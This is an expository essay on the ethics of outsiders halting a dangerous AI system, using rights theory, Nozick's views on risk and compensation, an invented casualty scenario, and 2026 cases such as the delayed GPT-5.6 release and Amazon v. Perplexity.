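# Who may consent or object when outsiders stop a dangerous AI system

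## The question and the ideas it depends on

An external intervention in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any action by someone other than its developer to halt, suspend or restrict it. Examples include a regulator's order and a missile aimed at a data centre. Each raises the moral questions of whose agreement gives an outsider the right to stop the system and whose objection counts against stopping it. The candidates are the developer, the users, the public, foreign states, and bystanders (people the system endangers who neither run nor use it).

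Governments already stop AI systems without having settled who may consent or object. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, which led the company to withdraw them from everyone. Perez argues that a law on stopping must settle who may stop what, under what conditions, and "against whose objection". Of forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped an informational, economic or social harm, the practical means usually existed but nobody had clear legal authority to use them.

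### A case with figures

Suppose a company runs an AI system with 50 million users. The best estimate is that the system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident over the next year that kills 1 million people, most of them bystanders. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths gives 100 expected deaths, which is the average toll if the same year were repeated many times. Stopping the system until engineers have repaired it would prevent the accident, but it would also cause 2 expected deaths among hospital patients who depend on the system. The company wants to keep running it.

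What the company is doing already has a name, risk imposition: exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

Outsiders could respond with varying severity. A chipmaker or a cloud provider could refuse to supply the company. A regulator could order it to suspend the system. A court could grant an injunction, a binding order enforceable with penalties. Someone could sabotage the system by cutting its power or corrupting its software. In the most severe case, a state could attack the data centres with armed force. The intervener is whoever carries out or orders the act. Any of them might act because of the same 100 expected deaths, but their acts would affect the company very differently, and describing those differences requires more exact terms than "rights".

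### Claims, duties and powers

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) supplied that vocabulary by separating four positions that people lump together in ordinary speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to her to pay them. A privilege is weaker, since it is only the absence of a duty to refrain. You have a privilege to pick up a shell on the beach, for example, because you have no duty to leave it there.

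Claims and privileges settle what people must and may do. Hohfeld's other two positions, powers and immunities, concern who can change that. A ship's captain has a power because she can give a midshipman a new duty by ordering him to scrub the deck. An immunity is protection from such changes. American citizens have an immunity against Congress because it has no constitutional ability to require them to kneel daily before a cross.

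| Position | A holds it when | B then has | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B has a duty to A | a duty | The company has a claim that others not wreck its servers |
| Privilege | A has no duty to refrain | no claim that A refrain | A chipmaker without a contract may decline to sell to the company |
| Power | A can change someone's claims or duties | a liability to the change | A regulator with statutory authority can give the company a duty to suspend |
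| Immunity | B cannot change A's claims or duties | a disability | A rival firm that "orders" a suspension changes nothing |

The forms of intervention now seem to differ in kind, not only in degree. A chipmaker that refuses to sell uses a privilege and breaches no duty, provided it has not signed a contract to deliver. Regulators and courts use powers. A saboteur has no such power, so the company's claim to its servers stands, and the saboteur either violates that claim or needs a reason why it does not hold or is outweighed. Armed force also involves the claims of guards and technicians not to be killed.

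Bystanders may have claims too. If a bystander has a claim that the company not endanger her life, the company owes that duty to her in particular, rather than to the world at large. Who can release the company from the duty depends on whom the company owes it to.

### Waiver, forfeiture and authorisation

You waive a right when you release someone from a duty they owe you. If you invite a neighbour in, you waive your claim that she stay off your property. Waivers can be narrow. In Bell's *Rights Reclamation*, a boxer waives his right against his opponent's punches during the match and regains it when the match ends. Someone who has consented can often withdraw that consent.

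Which rights a person can waive is disputed. Bell thinks that a person can waive any right, even the right to life, though he hesitates over selling oneself into slavery. Such disagreements rest on two theories of what rights are for. Will theorists hold that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty, so every right includes the power to waive it. Interest theorists hold that rights serve their holders' interests, which leaves room for rights that the holder cannot waive. The difference matters for infants, who will be among the bystanders of any large system, because they have an interest in staying alive but cannot release anyone from a duty.

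A person forfeits a claim by losing it through their own conduct, whether or not they agreed to lose it. In Bell's example, Brad threatens to shoot Olivia, who is innocent. If she has no other way to save herself, she may shoot him without violating any of his rights. Once Brad no longer poses a threat, he regains his rights against defensive force.

Theorists disagree about what conduct makes someone lose their claim against defensive force. Ferzan's *Forfeiture and Self-Defense* (2016) ties the loss to a voluntary choice to violate someone else's rights. Other theorists require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, but loses control through no fault of her own and is about to kill a pedestrian. On one account, she keeps her claim because she is not to blame; on another, she loses it because she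 knowingly took up a risky activity and the risk came true. Theorists could disagree in the same way about a careful company whose AI system is dangerous.

A claim against being harmed can also be outweighed while remaining in force. On this basis, a lesser-evil justification permits harming innocent people to prevent much greater harm. In the standard example, an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards a single workman, who has neither waived nor forfeited his right not to be killed. Because he still has that right, saving slightly more lives than are lost would not be enough to justify killing him, and many philosophers think that such a victim has a claim to compensation.

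Authorisation differs from all of these because it gives another party the right to act in your name. When you ask a neighbour to sign for your parcel, her signature counts as yours. Lending a friend your computer is a waiver, which does not entitle the friend to sell it on your behalf. You would have to give the friend a power to sell it, and whatever the friend then agreed with the buyer would bind you.

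### Legitimacy, legality and good results

Legitimacy is the moral right of a party to take or order an action. A motorist who sees another car speeding lacks the legitimacy to collect a fine, even though he may know exactly what the offence is and a fine might well make the road safer.

Whether it is legal to stop an AI system is a separate question from whether anyone has a moral right to stop it. If a statute let a minister shut down any AI system without giving reasons, an order under it would be lawful, but the minister might still have no moral right to give it. Sabotage is usually a crime, but that does not settle whether a saboteur could ever have a moral right to act.

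Many philosophers think that whether a stop has good results is also a separate question from who may order it. In the invented case, a stop prevents 100 expected deaths and causes 2, whether the order comes from a regulator, a foreign general or a competitor hoping to gain 50 million customers. If only results mattered, it would make no difference which of them gave the order.

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) distinguishes between justifying a type of state and showing that a particular state is legitimate. A type of state is justified if it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A particular state's legitimacy depends on its actual dealings with the people it commands, and in the tradition of John Locke, which Simmons defends, it depends on their consent. A state that an outside power imposed by force might protect everyone in its territory and still have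 no special right to rule them. On this view, lawfulness and stability are chiefly evidence that a state is good in certain ways.

Others, such as Joseph Raz, connect an authority's merit more closely to its right to give orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) summarises his view that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would better follow the reasons that already apply to you by obeying than by judging for yourself. A regulator that understood accident risks much better than the company did could therefore appeal to that knowledge as part of its right to give orders, whereas Simmons would count the knowledge as a reason to want such a regulator. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief in an authority. A poll can measure that belief without by itself establishing that the authority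 has the moral right people credit it with.

### Three acts that all pass for consent

A person who "consents" in a case involving a dangerous AI system may be doing any of three things. She may accept the risk, which is a waiver given to the developer. She may accept or refuse protection from the risk, which is a response to the intervener. Or she may authorise someone to act in her name.

*Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (Parry 2017) uses two examples to distinguish accepting a harm from refusing help. In the first, a boxer agrees to a fight. His opponent does not wrong him by hitting him, so an outsider may not injure the opponent to defend him. In the second, a man is in a lift and his enemy is sawing through the cable. A passer-by could save him by shooting the enemy, but the man is committed to non-violence and tells her not to. He has not agreed to be killed, so his enemy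 wrongs him just as much as before. His refusal concerns only what the passer-by may do.

In the invented case, the acts are entirely separate. A translator who uses the system every day reads the estimate and tells the company that she accepts her own share of the danger. This releases the company from a duty to her, but she has not told the regulator to keep away or appointed anyone to act for her. Similarly, a mountaineer can accept the risk of a fall without refusing rescue by helicopter.

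A farmer who has never used the system, by contrast, thinks the company wrongs him every day by running it, and he intends to sue if an accident injures him. He is also a pacifist and doesn't want anyone to bomb a data centre to protect him. Refusing that kind of protection doesn't waive any of his rights.

A bus driver would welcome protection from anyone. She is delighted when the regulator orders a stop, but the regulator is using its own statutory powers and not acting in her name. If it bungles the shutdown and patients die needlessly, she is not responsible for that in the way a client might be responsible for an agent's actions. One of the hospital patients joins an association and signs a form that lets it speak for her before the regulator. She has no settled view of the risk or the stop and leaves both to the association, so all she has done so far is authorise it to speak for her.

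Most bystanders do none of this, and many will never have heard of the system. Their silence does not waive any claims they have against the company, authorise anyone to speak for them, or count as a refusal of protection. The last point matters for the consent requirement, the principle that nobody may defend people who validly refuse defence. A refusal is valid if it comes from someone competent, informed and uncoerced. As Parry formulates it, a rescuer meets this requirement as long as the people being defended have not validly refused, much as doctors may treat an unconscious patient who has left no instructions against it.

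Some theories distinguish less sharply between accepting protection and authorising a protector. On one view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only the victim has the right to use defensive force at first, and a third party may use force only after the victim has transferred that right. Accepting protection can then look like a form of authorisation, and anyone who holds this view must also explain when others may defend people who are asleep and so cannot transfer the right. Even on this view, a rescuer may use the transferred right on his or her own account rather than in the victim's name.

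### Two kinds of standing

If you plan to paint your bedroom red, you owe a reply to a flatmate who sleeps there and objects, but not to a passer-by who dislikes red. The flatmate has moral standing to object, which means her situation obliges you to answer her objection rather than treat it as one more opinion. She does not have a veto, so you may still go ahead after hearing her out and giving her good reasons.

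A hospital patient whom the shutdown might kill seems to be in the flatmate's position, and a foreign newspaper columnist who only admires the company seems to be in the passer-by's. The company's shareholders, staff and healthy users are harder to classify.

Legal standing is the entitlement to have a court hear one's case. Federal courts in the United States require that the person has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. British courts require a sufficient interest in the matter. A bystander with a small share in a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster may have a serious moral complaint and still fail a test of imminent injury. A supplier that would lose fees if the system stopped may get a hearing, regardless of how those fees compare in importance with 100 expected deaths. Perez also writes of "epistemic standing", which concerns whose knowledge counts when someone starts, checks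 or contests a stop. An engineer who found the fault in the system might have a great deal of epistemic standing but no claim of her own at stake and no right to sue.

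## When the developer's own objection counts

The company in the invented case can argue that outsiders should leave it alone because it owns the system, the system has not harmed anybody yet, and nobody may interfere with a person who has violated no one's rights. If these premises are true and sufficient, an outsider who halts the system wrongs the company, even if the halt prevents 100 expected deaths.

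Owning the system does not give the company's objection enough support. Ownership gives the company claims against thieves and saboteurs, but it does not settle what the company may do to other people with its property. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people pay for the injuries such activities cause, even if they took reasonable precautions, and owning the dynamite does not give the blaster a right to hit the neighbours with debris.

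The second premise is true as the case stands, but it does not show that the company has violated nobody's rights. The company must also show that exposing people to a risk does not violate their rights as long as the harm has not occurred. Someone who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pulls the trigger will probably harm nobody, but few people would say that the stranger has no right to knock the gun away before the trigger is pulled.

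The third premise comes from libertarian political philosophy, and its best-known defender is the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he still held late in life that a society may force people only to respect negative rights (rights against interference). But his treatment of risky activities doesn't support the premise as the company states it.

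### Why Nozick neither permits every risk nor forbids them all

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, describes a person's rights as a boundary that others may cross with consent. He then asks why anyone should forbid crossing it without consent if the crosser pays full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off.

One of his answers is that if you could take my car and pay me only enough to leave me no worse off, you would keep the whole gain that we would otherwise have bargained over. Another is that people would live in fear. Suppose someone tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month afraid, even if $2,000 fully covered the injury, and if he never broke your arm, you would get nothing for your fear. Some injuries may also be impossible to compensate.

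Forbidding every crossing without prior consent would be no better. People could never be sure of avoiding punishment, because even well-meaning people cause accidents. For many worthwhile activities, nobody can identify the victims in advance, or finding and asking them would cost more than the activity is worth. For example, a train company cannot get consent from everyone who might stand too near the track.

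Risks raise a further problem, because a theory of rights needs a limit on how large a chance of harm is acceptable. The limit could be set by multiplying the chance of the harm by its size and choosing a maximum value. Nozick points out that the natural-rights tradition counts even the theft of a penny as a violation, so this maximum would have to be extremely low.

If the million deaths in the invented case could fall anywhere among the world's 8 billion people, each person's chance of being killed this year is 1 in 80 million. Valuing a life at $10 million makes the expected harm to each person 12.5 cents. If the line is set at a penny of expected harm, the company violates the rights of everyone on earth, and so do the operators of many ordinary factories and airlines. Raising the line to a dollar means the company violates nobody's rights, though the expected toll is still 100 deaths.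 Nozick doubts that the tradition has a principled way to choose where the line goes.

He instead sets out three possible rules for a risky activity. On the same figures, they would treat the company very differently.

| Rule | Result for the company |
|---|---|
| Forbid the activity | It must stop, even if no accident would ever have happened |
| Allow it if the risk-taker compensates those actually harmed | It pays nothing in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and $10 trillion in the other |
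| Allow it if the risk-taker compensates everyone exposed | It pays 12.5 cents to each of 8 billion people, or $1 billion in all |

No company could pay $10 trillion. Weil likewise argues that the damages from an AI accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to avoid making the harm even worse. He proposes that courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. This works only if near misses are common. If insurers could cover at most $10 billion, a company would face the full $10 trillion only if there were 1,000 near misses per catastrophe. With ten, it would face 1 per cent of that amount. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds to cover losses that ordinary insurance can't.

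Nozick thinks paying everyone exposed to the risk might be the next best course when the harm is death, but he expects arranging the payments to be enormously expensive. Sending 12.5 cents to each of 8 billion people would cost far more than the payments themselves. Unless the company can find credible insurance, the remaining rule is to forbid the activity.

### What the company could claim for being stopped

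Nozick's principle of compensation holds that those who forbid a risky activity must sometimes compensate the people they stop. His example is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. In a society built around cars, a ban puts him at a serious disadvantage, so the people it makes safer should compensate him, for instance by paying for his taxis. Nozick thinks we may have the right to forbid him to drive only on condition that we compensate him. This is his reply to the objection that we either have the right and owe him nothing, or lack it and should leave him alone.

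The condition does not apply to everyone. People who stop a man from playing Russian roulette on them owe him nothing. Neighbours who stop a factory owner from using an efficient but dangerous process do not owe him the profits he would have made from it. He has lost his most profitable option, but he is in no worse a position than other manufacturers, who have to make a living without endangering the neighbourhood.

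The AI company resembles the factory owner. Suppose the system would have earned it $3 billion this year, and an older, safer system would earn $1 billion. Under Nozick's principle, the company has no claim to the $2 billion difference. It also could not demand whatever bystanders would pay to be rid of the danger. Nozick calls such an exchange unproductive because the buyers get only what they would have had if the seller had never existed.

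The company would have a better case if the system were its only product and stopping it would ruin the company. Nozick allows that someone who has no other way to earn a living may deserve compensation for having to give up a dangerous livelihood. That would help a self-employed developer more than a corporation, whose engineers can usually find other jobs and whose shareholders can invest elsewhere.

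On Nozick's view, the company's third premise is false because outsiders may sometimes stop a person who has violated no one's rights, provided that they compensate that person for any serious disadvantage. His critics think he conceded too much or reasoned badly. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls his solution for risky acts "radically mistaken". Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick implicitly treats natural rights as restricted rather than absolute, and that his defence of the state fails at every step.

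A developer that sides with Warren and insists on absolute rights could reject the regulator's authority. It would also have to doubt the authority of the courts and police that protect its servers, because Warren concludes that believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified. And it would still have to show that its system does not violate the equally absolute rights of bystanders.

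### Losing a claim without being at fault

Interveners can also reply that the company has forfeited its claim against interference. Philosophers discuss this as liability to defensive harm. Frowe explains in *Liability and Necessity* that a person is liable to a harm if inflicting it would not wrong them, because they have no right against it.

A careful company will say that it has done nothing to lose its rights. A careful driver could say the same if her car went out of control and threatened to kill a pedestrian. Jeff McMahan, a leading writer on self-defence, still holds her liable to defensive harm because she knowingly took up a risky activity. Jonathan Quong thinks she keeps her right not to be harmed. Roughly, his test is whether her conduct would be acceptable only if the pedestrian had no right not to be killed, and careful driving is acceptable even though pedestrians have that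 right.

Quong's test is harder for the company to pass. Running the system for a year is expected to cause 100 deaths and prevent 2, so the benefits to its 50 million users would have to be very large to make this acceptable to people who have a right not to be killed.

McMahan's view raises a different difficulty, because the system will most likely never cause the accident, and stopping it would then avert no threat. Frowe discusses a similar case, in which a man points a gun at someone and neither of them knows that it is empty. Killing him would not defend anyone, but Frowe still thinks he is liable to be killed, because it is his fault that his target believes she must kill to survive. A developer that hid alarming test results might likewise be responsible for outsiders' mistaken belief that they had to act, though one that published an honest estimate is much less open to that charge.

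Nozick does not require fault for defence either. He lets H stand for the harm that an attacker threatens and r for the attacker's responsibility, from 0 to 1. A defender may inflict at most f(H) + r × H, where f(H) is at least as large as H. If H is 10 and f(H) is 12, the limit is 12 against a blameless attacker and 22 against a fully responsible one. Defenders must also use no more force than they need.

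Philosophers disagree about what happens when a defender breaks that last rule. Frowe imagines a murderer who has chased his victim to a cliff edge, unaware that the victim has both a gun and a parachute. Everyone in the debate agrees that the victim should jump rather than shoot. McMahan holds that a person can be liable only to necessary harm, so the murderer is not liable to be shot. If the victim shoots anyway, the murderer may be entitled to compensation, and possibly even to defend himself. Frowe finds this hard to accept. She thinks the murderer is liable because he is responsible for the threat, but that shooting him is still wrong because the victim had a less harmful way out.

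The same disagreement would arise if someone burned down the company's server hall when a court order would have stopped the system. On McMahan's view, the company would keep its right to object to the fire and could justly sue the arsonist. On Frowe's, the arsonist would still have acted wrongly, but the company might have lost its right to complain. Frowe also thinks that defenders should accept a greater burden to avoid harming someone who is only slightly responsible. A careful company could therefore expect interveners to be more patient with it than with a reckless one, for example by giving a few days' notice if the danger allows.

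Most of this theory is about killing and wounding, and a suspension need not involve either. Unless the AI system has claims of its own, the company could lose only property and trade. Money can compensate for most such losses, and engineers can restart a suspended system from a saved copy. Nozick also distinguishes people from things in his argument about fear. He would not spend a month in dread knowing that someone might take his car and fully compensate him afterwards. The law makes a related distinction in the privilege of public necessity, which can excuse a person who destroys property to avert a disaster.

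Stopping a machine therefore needs less justification than injuring a person. Someone who thinks it wrong to shoot a blameless engineer can consistently support switching off her computers. The dispute about the careful driver matters again if an intervener plans to bomb the data centre, because a night guard there has almost no responsibility for the risk, and the company cannot forfeit his claim not to be harmed.

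### Agreeing in advance to a stop

If the company agreed to be stopped, nobody would need to show that it had lost its claim. Some developers have moved in that direction. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Perez reports that his proposal included embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints on capability, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Anthropic also said it was giving outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

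A company that lets an evaluator in waives its claim that she keep out. She may then look around and report what she finds, but she gains no right to stop anything. If she tells the company to halt and it refuses, it has not broken any duty to her. To bind itself, the company would have to promise someone that it will stop, which gives that person a claim, or grant someone the power to order a stop.

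If the company changes its mind about an evaluator, the effect of its objection depends on what gave her authority. Suppose it welcomes her in January, and in June she produces the estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the company only gave her permission to be there, it can ask her to leave. If it signed a contract with a safety institute to suspend the system on her advice, only the institute can release it from that obligation, which would also bind a new chief executive. If a statute makes her approval a condition of operating, neither the company nor the institute can waive it.

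The idea that consent should always be revocable is much less plausible for a company than for a boxer, who must be free to leave the ring because his opponent is hitting his body. A company has no body, and it routinely binds itself for decades through loans and leases. If it could cancel its commitment as soon as somebody invoked it, the commitment would be useless to the people who relied on it.

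OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI developers would agree on the limits and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques and human capabilities grew. Altman and Brockman described their readiness to forgo superintelligence rather than surrender human control as "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

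The strength of such an agreement depends on who holds claims under it. If five developers promise only one another to respect a limit, any of them can object when another breaks it. But if all five later find the limit too expensive, they can release one another, and the bystanders it protected will have no say under the agreement. Earlier in 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher Jakub Pachocki called for an international body that could slow development if needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body could hold the developers to a limit they all wanted to drop.

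Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats proposed legislation separately from the voluntary actions Anthropic has taken. He also writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Once a law requires a company to hold a model back, the company can no longer withdraw, but its obligation then comes from the law rather than from its consent. Perez adds that the September proposals were about the pace of development and left open who may stop a system that is already running.

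### Did OpenAI consent to the delay of GPT-5.6?

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI first released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the broad release followed on 9 July.

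OpenAI complied with the request, though under protest, as Perez describes it. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. It said it complied because a limited preview was the strongest path to a broader release within weeks.

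A developer can protest a delay and still consent to it, just as a patient can complain bitterly about an operation and still agree to have it. OpenAI complained mainly about what would happen with future models, so the company can be read as agreeing to one delay while refusing to set a precedent.

It is less clear exactly what OpenAI agreed to. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI knew that it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's own announcement says only that it had told the government which partners were participating, which is different from agreeing to let the government veto them.

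The more serious doubt is whether OpenAI agreed under pressure. Two weeks earlier, the government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and OpenAI could guess what might follow a refusal. But OpenAI did not report any threat, and a source told Axios that it had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order. The government's formal position was also weak. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements and notes that the June executive order on AI expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

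Whether pressure invalidates consent depends largely on whether the other side has a right to do what it threatens. A tenant who pays overdue rent because the landlord threatens to sue has made a valid payment. A shopkeeper who pays a gangster not to break his windows has not freely agreed. On Nozick's account of unproductive exchange, the deal is wrong because the shopkeeper gets only what he would have had if the gangster had never existed.

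If the government had a right to hold back GPT-5.6 until it had finished testing, OpenAI was like the tenant, and the government did not need its consent. If the government had no such right but would have punished a refusal, OpenAI was more like the shopkeeper, and its consent counted for little. Its consent could make a moral difference of its own only if OpenAI could have refused without a penalty, which is hard to believe given what had just happened to Anthropic. The delay is therefore poor evidence that developers have accepted government control over releases.

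Warren mentions a more sweeping argument, which Loren Lomasky finds in John Rawls's work, that morally relevant consent cannot exist between parties whose power is unequal in certain ways. Applied strictly, this could invalidate almost any agreement between a company and its government, including those the company sought. Warren himself endorses a version of the principle that clear-headed, informed consent justifies how an institution treats the person who consents. Even under that principle, OpenAI could have consented only for itself, not for the customers who had to wait another thirteen days.

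### When the company has nothing left to waive

The company's consent matters only while it has a claim against interference that it could waive. If running the system already violates bystanders' claims, or if the company has forfeited its own claim, outsiders may stop the system without the company's agreement. An earlier promise to let others stop the system would then be useful mainly as evidence, and a refusal would not restore the company's claim.

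This reply is sound, but it covers only what is needed to end the danger. A company that has lost its claim to run one system still has its claims to its trade secrets and its other products. It also regains its claim to run the system once engineers repair the fault, just as an attacker regains his rights when he stops attacking. The loss of the claim also does not settle who may stop the system.

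The company can also dispute the facts and so deny that it has lost its claim. If the true chance of an accident were 1 in 10 million, running the system for a year would cause 0.1 expected deaths and stopping it would cause 2, so the case for stopping it would fail. The company has an obvious motive to understate the danger, but it also knows the system better than anyone else. An intervener should therefore answer this objection with evidence, but can give much less weight to an objection that rests on ownership alone. Anthropic objected on factual grounds in June, when it argued that the flaw behind the government's order was narrow and already known.

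## Whether users can accept a risk that falls on others

The company in the invented case could appeal to its customers' choices instead of its own rights. Fifty million adults have chosen to use the system, many of them every day, so the company might say that they have accepted its risks. On this argument, an outsider who halted the system would be overruling their decision and would have no remaining grounds for objection.

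This argument works only if using the system counts as valid consent to its dangers, which is doubtful, and if that consent also covers people who do not use it, which is false.

### What users agree to

Consent, like refusal, is valid only if the person is informed and uncoerced. It is also limited in scope, so a patient who agrees to knee surgery has not agreed to hip surgery. According to Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful*, consent works in medicine because patients know which procedure they will have, who will perform it and roughly what to expect.

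Terms of service seldom tell users how dangerous a system is. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for a social network that did not exist. Ninety-eight per cent missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child. Students joining a free website had little reason to read carefully, and people might read a warning about deaths more closely. But if an AI company's terms mentioned accidents only in a clause limiting its liability, a user could read all forty pages and still not learn how dangerous the system is.

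Even a careful explanation may not be enough for informed consent. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future* describes studies that use machine learning to predict people's mental health from their smartphone data. The researchers must explain the risks to each participant, but nobody can say exactly how the software reaches its conclusions.

Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at the news site Vox, argued in 2024 that using AI does not mean consenting to what the major AI companies are doing. One of her reasons is that users are poorly informed, and few know, for example, how much energy the systems consume. Another is that people feel pressure to use AI. She thinks many do so because they fear falling behind at work, much as she stays on the social network X, where she would rather not be, because journalists are expected to be there.

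Pressure is a weaker reason than ignorance to doubt users' consent. A commuter who drives because there is no bus is also under pressure, yet few people would deny that she has accepted the ordinary risks of driving. Her consent would be more doubtful if the car company had bought the bus line and closed it. Similarly, an AI company can rely less on its users' consent if it helped remove their alternatives.

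Samuel's last argument is that someone who consents to a particular AI system has not thereby consented to the building of artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can reason at least as well as people in every area. Similarly, a ferry passenger has not approved the shipping line's plan for a nuclear-powered fleet. The argument holds even for users who are fully informed and under no pressure. If their subscriptions pay for the research, well-informed customers may have some responsibility for it, but they have not accepted every risk the company takes with the money.

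In the invented case the danger comes from the system people already use, so the gap in scope is smaller, but using the system is almost no evidence that someone accepts the risk. A skier who thinks a slope is too dangerous can stay off it, so her decision to ski is evidence that she accepts the danger. A translator who cancels her subscription to the AI system loses its benefits but still has the same 1 in 80 million chance of dying in an accident that could strike anywhere, and one cancellation in 50 million will not persuade the company to stop. Even a user who wished nobody had built the system would therefore have good reason to keep using it.

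### Assumption of risk

Under the legal doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who understands a danger and voluntarily faces it cannot sue the person who created it. A signed release or her conduct may show that she accepted the danger.

A well-known example is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1929. A young man had broken his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island whose attraction was that it made people fall over. He had watched others fall before he got on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled against him and remarked that "the timorous may stay at home." Unlike an injury on the Flopper, an AI accident can harm people who stay at home.

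Courts do not enforce every release. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to give up any claim for negligence before admitting him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement, partly because people who need treatment cannot realistically bargain. A hospital patient who depends on the AI system could make a similar argument about the system's terms of service.

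More importantly, a waiver binds only the person who makes it. If a piece of the Flopper had flown off and hit a woman on the pavement, the amusement park could not have used the riders' willingness to be thrown about as a defence against her. She would have had her own claim, which only she, or someone with authority to act for her, could give up. Courts are cautious even about that authority, and in many American states a parent cannot sign away a child's right to sue over a future injury.

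This limit defeats nearly all of the company's argument. The 50 million users make up 0.625 per cent of the world's population, so if an accident is equally likely to kill anyone, they account for 0.625 of the 100 expected deaths. Even if every user gave valid consent, nobody would have agreed to the remaining 99 or more. With a billion users, 87.5 would remain. The company would also need the bystanders' consent, and the farmer who has never opened the program has not authorised its users to consent on his or her behalf.

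### What the courts decided in *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity has tested whether a user's permission can replace Amazon's. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

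Users of Perplexity's assistant, Comet, had allowed it into their Amazon accounts. But on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before any trial. Search Engine Journal quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon." Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the user's consent did not replace Amazon's.

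Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, a company kept entering Facebook accounts with their users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The judges imagined a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend can let him open the box, but the man also needs the bank's permission to be in the building.

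The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated Chesney's injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The three judges took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and the law applies to a person who does so. They regarded the assistant as a tool, so in their view the user was the one entering Amazon's computers.

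On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

In the August ruling, the judges decided who had accessed Amazon's computers. They did not need to decide whose permission that person required, so the ruling doesn't establish that a user's consent is enough, although an AI company might read it that way. Suppose a tenant lends a friend her key and a court rules that the tenant, not the friend, opened the door. That ruling wouldn't give the tenant any right to let people into her neighbour's flat.

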